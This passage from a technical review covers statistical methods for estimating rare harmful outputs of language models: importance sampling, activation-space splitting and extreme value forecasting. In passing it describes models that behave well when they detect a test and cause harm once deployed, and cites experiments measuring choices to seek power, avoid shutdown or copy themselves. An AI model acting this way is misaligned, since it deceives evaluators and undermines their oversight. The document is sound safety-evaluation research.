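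In 99.8% of tests with 10,000 draws, no failure from B appears. About 1,000 prompts from A fail, and the estimate is 10 failures a day with a standard error of 0.3. The true number is 50. In the other 0.2% of tests, a failure from B appears. Its weight is 0.0002/0.000001, or 200, which raises the estimate to about 20,000 failures a day. The estimate averages 50 over all possible tests, but the developer runs only one test.

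The true standard error is about 890 failures a day, but the developer calculates 0.3 because they can use only the failures that appeared. More draws of the same kind would shrink the reported error further, and the estimate would stay at 10 until the test became large enough to reach B.

The estimate went wrong because it does not meet the exact condition that Beh and colleagues prove. For the estimate to be reliable, a typical failure from ordinary use must add only a small amount to it, compared with the true rate, if the proposal draws that failure. Here, four out of five real failures come from B, and drawing any one of them would add 400 times the true rate.

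The same thing can happen with a single variable. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a normally distributed quantity that causes a failure when it is either very high or very low. Suppose its mean is 0, its standard deviation is 1, and failures occur above 4 and below −3. A proposal centred on 4 covers the upper region well but almost never samples the lower one, which contains 98% of the failures. The estimate is about 3 in 100,000, while the true rate is about 140 in 100,000. Arief and colleagues prove that in such cases the error calculated from the sample can look acceptable while the real error is far larger.

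Dividing an importance sampling estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on the true failure rate with 95% confidence, however bad the proposal is. This works because the estimate is never negative and its average is the true rate, so it can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. No similar multiplier gives an upper bound, because a proposal can miss any share of the failures.

### Guarding against missed families

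Mixing in ordinary traffic reduces the standard error. If half of the 10,000 prompts in the two-family case come from ordinary traffic, the true standard error falls from 890 failures a day to about 90. But that half contains only about one prompt from B, so the test still misses B's failures about 82% of the time.

The ordinary prompts can also provide an upper bound. If none of those 5,000 prompts fails outside family A, and they are independent, the rule of three limits the other failures to 600 a day. Adding the upper limit for A, about 11 a day, gives a total of about 611. This is higher than the 300 a day that 10,000 ordinary prompts without a failure would give, because importance sampling measures the known danger precisely but leaves half as many ordinary prompts for detecting unknown ones.

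Stratifying by family means deciding in advance how many prompts to draw from each family, then weighting each family's failure rate by its share of the traffic. If B were on the list, 100 random prompts from it would almost certainly reveal the problem. Suppose the 100 families in the running example made up all the traffic, in equal shares, and the developer drew prompts at random within each. A test with no failures would then give a bound of 0.03% again, however much the families differed in risk. Clustered tests have much higher bounds because some families may be missing from the test. A complete list of families would make those higher bounds unnecessary, but nobody has one for a general-purpose chatbot.

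Developers can also use several proposals at once, each aimed at a different kind of failure. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes ways of combining them that keep the variance within a known factor of the variance under the best single proposal. This helps when the developer doesn't know which proposal is best, but not if all of them miss the same family of failures.

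Engineers have tried to make the search for failures more thorough. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that, in a test problem with three separate failure regions, a standard proposal missed the third and gave a biased estimate. A proposal with heavier tails, which samples extreme cases more often, was more likely to find it. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several proposals together and push them apart so that they sample different regions. These methods rely on a numerical measure of how close each case is to failure, and many harmful behaviours have no natural measure of this kind. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rough signal instead. If the failure is an AI agent deleting important data, for example, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete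 command. The signal can include many harmless cases, but if it leaves out some kinds of failure, the proposal may never produce them.

Weight diagnostics can reveal some bad proposals. One is the effective sample size, here the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones, which is low when a few large weights dominate. Another, k̂, measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends warning users when k̂ is above 0.7, because the estimate and its stated error are then unreliable. Small samples need a stricter limit, such as 0.63 for 500 draws under the formula 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026).

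No diagnostic can use the weights of failures that were never sampled. In the two-family case, the 1,000 failures from A all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 1,000, which signals no problem. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which uses the effective sample size to adjust its training. Failures that the proposal never draws can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high. A bad diagnostic result is therefore a good reason to reject an estimate, but passing the diagnostic is only weak evidence that the proposal has covered everything.

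Arief and colleagues obtain an upper bound by estimating the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain every failure. The bound is guaranteed only if failures follow a regular pattern. For example, if a car crashes at some speed and distance from an obstacle, it must also crash at any higher speed and shorter distance. The rewording experiment showed that prompts have no such ordering, so we can't infer from one failure which other prompts will fail.

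### Access to the model and reliance on the judge

Steering or retraining a model requires access to its weights, so an outside tester can't use these methods on a closed model without the company's cooperation. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answers. The probabilities must also match those of the deployed system. If the company changes the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, each query's risk of failure changes too.

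Changing the mix of prompts requires only the model's answers, but the developer has to know how likely each prompt is in deployment. This is easy for the arithmetic templates, where every prompt is equally likely by design. In real traffic, nobody knows the probability of a particular question, but a developer may know roughly what share of queries concerns medicine or programming. That is enough to weight whole subjects, provided that the test prompts within each subject resemble what users ask.

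Importance sampling does not correct the judge's mistakes, and one false alarm can carry a very large weight. In the half-and-half test of the two-family case, wrongly flagging one ordinary answer would add about 200 failures a day to the estimate.

A good proposal produces many real failures on which to measure the judge's sensitivity, but the measurement covers only those kinds of failure. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways the judge doesn't recognise. The judge would label these failures safe whichever proposal was used.

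## Estimating failures that no test input has triggered

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate only after it has produced some failures. For the worst kinds of harm, a developer may never find a failure, however long they search. The Alignment Research Center is looking for methods that could estimate the probability even then. In its example of the engineering assistant that must never suggest a doomsday device, a red team looks for project descriptions that would make it do so and finds none. The Center treats the team's search as a random process that produces inputs, and asks how likely that process is to produce an input that causes a catastrophe. If the probability is one in a trillion, the team will almost certainly never see a catastrophe.

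Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. They give the cryptographic function SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random, as an easy case. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but anyone can estimate that a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it, by treating the output as random.

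Such small probabilities matter because the mix of inputs can change. Suppose the model in the running example always fails on one kind of query, which makes up one in a billion of today's queries. At a million queries a day, the model fails once in nearly three years. If someone publishes a query of this kind as a jailbreak and the share grows to one in 10,000, the model fails 100 times a day. A developer would therefore want an estimate over a much wider mix of inputs than today's traffic, so that every plausible future query has at least a small chance of appearing.

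Both papers also discuss a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and does harm once deployed. The Center argues that even a model very good at spotting tests will occasionally mistake one for real use. A harmless model would practically never cause something as complicated as a catastrophe by accident, so a rough estimate might be enough to tell the harmful model from the harmless one. The Center concedes that this fails if the model does harm only when given an input that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle.

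### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens in eight styles, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words, or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. Each model gives every one of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. A "failure" meant that the model output one particular target token next.

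To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per style. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per style with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would produce even the most common target less than once on average.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first makes each input token more or less likely according to how much it tends to raise the target's logit, but draws every token independently, so it would struggle if the target appeared only when the last two tokens matched. The second can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, favouring replacements that should raise the target's logit, then accepts or rejects the change by a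 rule that keeps the walk near inputs with high target logits.

Quadratic logit decomposition can estimate the probability of a target output even when no sampled input triggers it. The method runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the activation just before the final step, a list of 512 numbers that determines all the logits. It splits each activation into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target.

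Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large on 1 input in 10,000. About 6.6 of the recorded activations would then have a large first part, and about as many would have a large second part. Pairing every recorded first part with every recorded second part gives 4.3 billion pairs. Both parts are large in about 43 of them, or 1 in 100 million, even if no recorded activation has both.

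This estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent. If the second part is large on 1% of the inputs where the first is large, the true probability is 1 in a million, a hundred times the estimate. Wu and Hilton rescale the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be large on the same inputs.

The method also depends on both parts contributing. For an output with a probability of 1 in a billion, it takes about 32,000 samples if the parts contribute equally and 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other. If only one part contributes, it takes a billion samples, the same as ordinary sampling.

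The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It did little better than giving the same estimate for every token. For the other methods, the table shows the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong, converted from the errors Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
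| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Search with independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk search | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The searches performed best, and the random walk overtook the other search as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because tokens interact more in larger models. Many more samples improved quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, and it still performed worse than the searches. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the method's assumption of independence.

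These figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other target tokens, which a developer would not have. The targets were also outputs that ordinary inputs did trigger, given billions of attempts, so that the estimates could be checked. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about outputs that searching can't find, which are the ones the other methods are needed for.

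### Multiplying probabilities that are not independent

To illustrate what it hopes to do, the Center describes a catastrophe that requires 20 unusual features inside the model to be active at once. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the same inputs activate all 20, the probability is 1 in 100. Even partial correlation could change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

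The Center also describes a small network for which analysing one layer at a time gives a wrong estimate. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. An analysis that keeps only a simple summary of each layer loses the connection between the two answers, so it treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

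### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. It needs a score that measures how close each case comes to failure, and it divides the way to failure into levels of increasing score. If the levels are L₁ to L₆, and reaching L₆ counts as a failure, then

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L₆, given L₅)

This is exact however strongly the levels depend on one another, because each factor is conditional on the level before. With 1,000 cases and a survival rate of one in ten, the procedure is:

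1. Draw 1,000 cases from ordinary use and score them.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 cases again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, and reject any change that takes it below the level.
5. Set the next level at the score of the new top 100, and repeat until the level reaches failure.

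If this takes six levels, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, which is one failure a day in the running example. The method can produce this estimate even if none of the original 1,000 cases was a failure.

Without the changes in step 4, no copy could score higher than the best original case. The changes must also follow an acceptance rule that keeps the population representative of ordinary cases above the level. If they make the copies fully independent again, each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over six levels that adds up to 0.054, a standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million cases to be as precise, although each small change in step 4 also requires a calculation.

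When failures are clustered, the estimate can miss a whole group of them from the first level onward. Suppose a second group of failures develops only from 1 in 5,000 of the cases above the first level. A population of 1,000 cases above that level has an 82% chance of containing none that lead to the second group. Unless a small change to some case happens to lead there, every later level will contain cases from only the first group, and the final estimate will leave out the second. Importance sampling misses groups of failures in the same way.

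### Splitting in activation space

Text is hard to change slightly, since replacing one word can alter everything that follows. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to the model's activations, which are lists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target appears when the score reaches zero. The paper uses 2,000 activations and proposes 900 small changes to each at every level. It judges which changes are plausible using a probability distribution fitted to about 65,000 recorded activations.

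They used the same models, input styles and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton, but scored the estimates without adjusting them. The table gives the average loss under two scoring rules. A lower loss is better, and losses are comparable only under the same rule.

| Method | Equal penalties: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
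| Random-walk search | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Search with independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting was clearly best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, quadratic logit decomposition was best on all three. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, whereas splitting's estimates are closer on average but sometimes far too low.

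The searches, which had ranked first in the earlier study, now ranked last. For the rarest tokens, they often found no triggering input, so they returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had turned those zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

Splitting's lead under equal penalties is less secure than it looks in the table. A target with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its "true" probability is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat quadratic logit decomposition on all three models. It still did for targets that appeared 50 to 200 times, which corresponds to probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million. For more common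 tokens, quadratic logit decomposition was sometimes better.

Splitting in activation space can also underestimate failure rates because the fitted distribution treats the 512 rescaled numbers in an activation as independent, which makes it too unlikely that many of them are extreme together. Parulekar and Liu checked 12 hexadecimal targets on the two-layer model. When they used a bell curve for each number, 11 of the 12 estimates were too low by a factor of at least 1,000. Their usual distribution, which allows more extreme values, reduced this to one, and a version that lets all the numbers become extreme together reduced it to none. The choice of distribution hardly mattered for the two other input styles they checked, so a developer who tested only on inputs like those could easily miss the problem.

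### Why the scoring rule decides which method is best

Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule has a setting, α, that controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If q is the true probability and p is the estimate, the loss is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A further weight makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare events. For tenfold errors, ignoring ε, the losses are:

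| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 284 |

One half of the results table uses α = 1.5 and the other uses α = 2. With α = 2, the rule is the same as the one Wu and Hilton used, except for ε.

Suppose the true rate is one failure a day. One method always estimates ten a day, while a second is exactly right half the time and otherwise estimates one failure every ten days. At α = 1.5, the second method has the lower average loss, 1.5 against 3.0. At α = 2, the first has the lower average loss, 1.4 against 3.3. The choice between them therefore depends on how serious an underestimate is relative to an overestimate.

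For audits of catastrophic risk, where underestimates do far more harm than overestimates, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6, with extra weight on the rarest events. All these rules are proper, so a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting it.

However, a strongly asymmetric rule can favour useless estimates. At α = 4, answering 100% for a one-in-a-billion event gives a loss of only 0.17, the same as underestimating its probability by a third. Even at α = 2, answering 100% for every token would give a loss of between 10.5 and 19.7 per token. That is lower than the average loss of every method in the table on the two- and four-layer models, because a few extreme underestimates dominate those averages. A developer choosing a method for a catastrophic risk should therefore also check that it can give low estimates when the risk is low.

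### Sampling whole answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study whole passages of text rather than single tokens, which are a poor model of a catastrophe. They had TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, continue a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. They then estimated how often the result would be very hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They also studied passages that the model assigned unusually high or low probabilities.

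Their method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a modified version of the one before. It cuts the current passage at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new passage replaces the old one if it is more extreme, but only some of the time if it is less extreme, and less often when the researchers set a stronger bias towards extreme text. They ran the process at many bias strengths, then reweighted all the samples to recover the model's ordinary behaviour.

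Dorman and colleagues used about 8 million generated passages to study text with properties that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion samples, according to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Ordinary sampling would need more than 10 million times as many passages to expect a single example. However, no one has independently checked the rarest estimates. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by almost 100%, and Dorman and colleagues say only that they are probably of the right order of magnitude.

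The chains also got stuck when strongly biased towards unreadable text. They often settled on repetition, such as a friend of the rhinoceros whose name repeated "ru" for dozens of syllables. Almost any new ending was easier to read, so the process rejected it. Changes near the beginning of a passage were especially unlikely to be accepted, because they meant rewriting nearly everything after them.

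Dorman and colleagues ran several chains at each strength and discarded the results where the chains disagreed too much. This check can detect chains stuck in different places, but not a kind of failure that every chain has missed. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own test events, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Applying the method to safety also requires a suitable score. A judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can't guide the chain, because nearly every passage gets the same verdict. Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute, such as the number of suspicious words. The ideal score would be the probability that a partly written answer will end in failure, but Yang and colleagues point out that, before the first word, this is the probability the developer is trying to estimate.

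Liu and colleagues look for a score in the model's internal activity, which can contain early signs of whether an answer will turn out to be safe. Their method resembles multilevel splitting. It starts many answers to the same prompt, pauses them at intervals and groups those with similar activity. It then samples about the same number of continuations from each group, however rare the group is.

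Suppose 2 out of 1,000 partial answers look risky. Together they carry a weight of 0.002. If the method makes 100 copies of them in total, each copy carries a weight of 0.00002, and if five copies end harmfully, they add 0.0001 to the estimated query risk. The weights keep the estimate correct on average even if the grouping is poor, but it may then be no more precise than ordinary sampling. The 100 copies are also less informative than 100 separate answers, because they share only two beginnings.

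### The distance to deployed models

Liu and colleagues tested their method on safety tasks with both small and modern large models, but each estimate covers only a single prompt. The methods that cover a whole distribution of inputs have worked only on models with up to four layers, with random strings of tokens as inputs and single tokens as outputs. As Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. Real harm usually requires a long answer or a series of actions. In principle, the rare event could be a second model classifying such an answer as harmful, but then the method would have to analyse both models.

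Splitting in activation space may also find activations that don't correspond to any text a user could type, in which case the estimate includes failures that can't happen. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence rather than guaranteed bounds, and advise checking them against real inputs. Their method took 300 to 400 times as long per target as quadratic logit decomposition, even on these tiny models.

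The Alignment Research Center's original idea of calculating the probability from the network's structure, without sampling, has had some success on even simpler systems. Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues whose calculations can outperform sampling, including for rare events. The networks in that paper are untrained, with random weights, so they have no learned behaviour for a developer to check.

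Computing power may be a smaller obstacle for the methods that sample text. Dorman and colleagues generated about a billion tokens for their estimates. At the rate Google reported for Gemini in 2025, processing that many tokens takes a few seconds. Doing the same for each of the 10,000 prompts in the running example would take about seven hours, if larger models and longer answers needed no more samples. The developer would still need a score that rises on the way to every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has seen.

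## Forecasting the worst queries with extreme value theory

The methods of the previous section need a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. Jones and colleagues use the query risk, because a query with a risk of one in 1,000 is much closer to failure than a query with a risk of one in a billion, even though both nearly always get a safe answer. They measure the risks of a few hundred or a few thousand test queries, look at how quickly the highest ones rise, and extrapolate to estimate the highest risks among the much larger number of queries in deployment.

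### What the theory says about extremes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns independent draws from one distribution. If their maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable pattern as the number of draws grows, that pattern is one of three types. The type depends on the upper tail of the distribution:

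| Type of limit | Upper tail of the individual values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Thins out roughly exponentially | Exponential, normal, lognormal |
| Fréchet | Thins out slowly, as a power law | Pareto |
| Reversed Weibull | Stops at an upper limit | Uniform |

The theorem doesn't give the number of draws needed for the pattern to hold, so a developer can't be sure that a test is large enough.

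The highest risk among n queries depends partly on which queries are drawn, so forecasts estimate a fixed quantity close to it, Q(n), the risk level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Among n independent queries, at least one reaches Q(n) with a probability of about 63%.

### The Gumbel-tail method

A risk can't exceed 1, so a straight line through the risks themselves would sooner or later give impossible values. Jones and colleagues convert each query risk p into a score that has no upper or lower limit:

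ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A risk of 0.0001 has a score of −2.2, a risk of 0.5 has a score of 0.4, and a risk of 0.99 has a score of 4.6.

The method assumes that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. If that distribution has location μ and scale β, the share of queries with scores above ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)

Far up the tail, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε. Taking logarithms gives ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line. The forecast then takes four steps:

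1. Measure the query risks of m test queries and convert them to scores.
2. Keep the ten highest scores, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries score above the i-th highest.
3. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n, solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a risk, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The reason to expect a Gumbel tail is an analogy with training. A language model's training loss is an average of −ln p over the correct next tokens, and it tends to fall as a power law as training compute increases. Jones and colleagues treat drawing more queries as a similar kind of optimisation, which would make −ln p for the worst query fall as a power law in n. This analogy is only suggestive, so the method should be judged by how well it forecasts.

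They also argue that the line is straight for every distribution whose maxima tend to a Gumbel. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that this holds only over short stretches. The maxima of a normal distribution tend to a Gumbel, but the logarithm of its tail keeps curving, so a long straight-line extrapolation is inaccurate.

To see the method at work, suppose that one query in 100 has a risk of at least 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 0.001, or 10⁻³. A tenfold rarer query has an exponent three-quarters as large, and the straight line continues this pattern:

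| One query in | Exponent | Risk of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

At a million queries a day, the riskiest query of the day would fail about one time in 20. If the risk instead kept rising tenfold at every step, the forecast failure rate for that query would be 100%.

Extending the line magnifies errors in the measured risks. If the one-in-1,000 risk were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the one-in-a-million query would be 15%. If it were 0.0005, the forecast would be 1.4%.

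The test in the running example does not provide the inputs for such a forecast. With one safe answer per prompt, every estimated risk is zero, and a risk of zero has no finite score. The developer would first have to estimate the query risks by repeated or importance sampling. The forecast uses only the ten highest risks, so Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could stop sampling early from queries unlikely to be among them.

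### Three forecasts from one line

The line gives forecasts of three quantities. The highest query risk among n queries is Q(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, and the method finds it from the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold. Forecasting the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, requires a simulation. Each simulated query gets a random rank by risk. Its risk comes from the test data if that rank is within the tested range and from the line if it is beyond.

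In the worked example, the three forecasts for a day of a million queries look very different:

| Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Highest query risk | About 5% |
| Frequency of queries with a risk above 10% | One in 6.6 million, or about one a week |
| Chance of at least one failure | Over 99% |

The model would almost certainly fail during the day even though it would probably answer its riskiest query safely. The top 1% of queries would cause about five failures a day. The thousands of queries with risks between 0.01% and 0.56% would cause nearly four-fifths of these failures, and the ten riskiest queries would cause only about 6%. Finding and patching the worst queries would therefore prevent very few failures in this example. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk can be high when no single query is very risky.

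### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers measured the risks of these queries on two Claude models and their base models.

Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most tests the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or that it would supply the key word once the sentence had begun. These probabilities are quick to compute, but they leave out every other way the model could give the same information.

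To forecast the highest query risk, Jones and colleagues split the queries for each substance into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, so ordinary queries influence it as much as risky ones. The table also includes a second set of experiments, on misaligned choices. They report average errors as logarithms, which the table converts into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

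| Experiment | Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence | Highest query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful key word | Frequency above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Harmful sentence | Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choice | Highest query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice | Frequency above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average error factor of 47, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

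The frequency forecasts covered only cases where risky queries were too rare for the test set to represent them properly. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the typical error from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4. Much of the error therefore seems to come from chance differences in which queries end up in the top ten, and a developer with only one test set can't reduce it by averaging.

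In a smaller experiment with real sampling, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries 100 times, or 500 times for some substances, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained the key word. The forecasts of the highest query risk were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for using the highest risk in the test set as the forecast. The error is much smaller than the factor of 47, but this experiment also left much less room for large errors, because 100 answers can't measure a risk below 1% and so all the measurable risks lay within two or three orders of magnitude.

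The experiments on misaligned choices used 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. The query risk was the probability that it chose the misaligned answer under a given system prompt. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged the risk over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in open-ended use.

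In both sets of experiments, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this to the fitting procedure. The assumed shares i/(m + 1) make the top scores look slightly more common than they typically are, and fitting the line by predicting the shares from the scores makes the forecast rise too fast. Even on a perfectly straight tail, extrapolating a hundredfold from ten scores gives, on average, the highest score expected among 4.6 times as many queries as intended. Other assumed shares can remove this bias, but not the noise. For a forecast from 44 test prompts to 891 deployment prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply a typical error as large as the effect of changing the number of deployment prompts 25-fold. No comparable method using the same ten scores could reduce the error below the effect of about a tenfold change.

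The published tests extrapolate at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the worked example already goes that far for one day of traffic. Extending the same line to a year, or 365 million queries, gives a highest query risk of about 25%, but nobody has tested the method that far out. Jones and colleagues also list uncertainty estimates as future work, so the 5% and 25% figures are best guesses, not upper bounds.

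### Risky queries that arrive together

These forecasts assume that deployment queries are independent, but risky queries can arrive in bunches, for instance when a user rewords a refused request several times. Extreme value theory describes such bunching with the extremal index θ, which Leadbetter defined for sequences of dependent values.

Let τ be the expected number of queries above a high threshold. If the queries are independent, the chance that none exceeds the threshold is about e^(−τ). Dependence changes this to e^(−θτ), where θ lies between 0 and 1. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) explains that the type of limit otherwise stays essentially the same.

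Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Some variations on the extremal index*, where each number in a sequence of independent random numbers is replaced by the largest of itself and the next two. Every very large number then appears three times in a row, and θ is 1/3. In general, 1/θ is the average size of a bunch, although *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018) covers exceptions.

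For a million queries and a threshold that one query in a million exceeds, τ is 1:

| | θ = 1 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one query above the threshold in a day | 63% | 10% |
| Average size of a bunch | 1 | 10 |
| Average number of such queries per day | 1 | 1 |

When risky queries bunch together, the highest risk among n queries behaves like the highest among θn independent ones. With θ = 0.1, the worked example's forecast for the riskiest query of the day would be the one-in-100,000 figure, 2.1%, instead of 5.4%. Ignoring this bunching in deployment makes the forecast too high, which is safer than making it too low.

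A developer can estimate θ by splitting a traffic log into blocks, such as hours, and dividing the number of blocks that contain a query above the threshold by the total number of queries above the threshold. If 500 queries exceed the threshold and they fall in 50 separate hours, θ is about 0.1. The blocks have to be long enough to hold an entire cluster of these queries but short enough that they rarely hold two clusters.

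The threshold must also be low enough for the log to contain some examples, and θ may differ at higher levels. Knowing that neighbouring queries are strongly correlated is not enough for a developer to estimate θ. Buriticá and colleagues analyse a sequence in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. With normally distributed noise, θ is 1 for any φ between −1 and 1, so the most extreme values do not bunch in the limit. If the noise has a power-law tail with exponent α, the index for the size of the values is 1 − |φ|^α. With φ = 0.9, this gives bunches of about three for α = 4 and ten for α = 1.

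Leadbetter's definition also assumes that traffic follows the same statistical pattern throughout, and interpreting θ in terms of bunches requires queries far apart to be nearly independent. If the pattern changes, for instance after someone publishes a jailbreak, a single value of θ is not enough. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) replaces θ with a function of time. θ can also be defined for values on a grid instead of in a sequence. In an example from *Extremal clustering and cluster counting for spatial random fields* (2022), each point takes the largest value in a surrounding patch, and θ is 1 divided by the number of points in the patch. The grid version may be closer to prompt families, which have neighbours but no natural order.

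### When one family supplies the top ten

Clustering in the test set causes a different problem. The line depends on only ten scores, and if all ten come from the same family of prompts, it describes how risk varies within that family.

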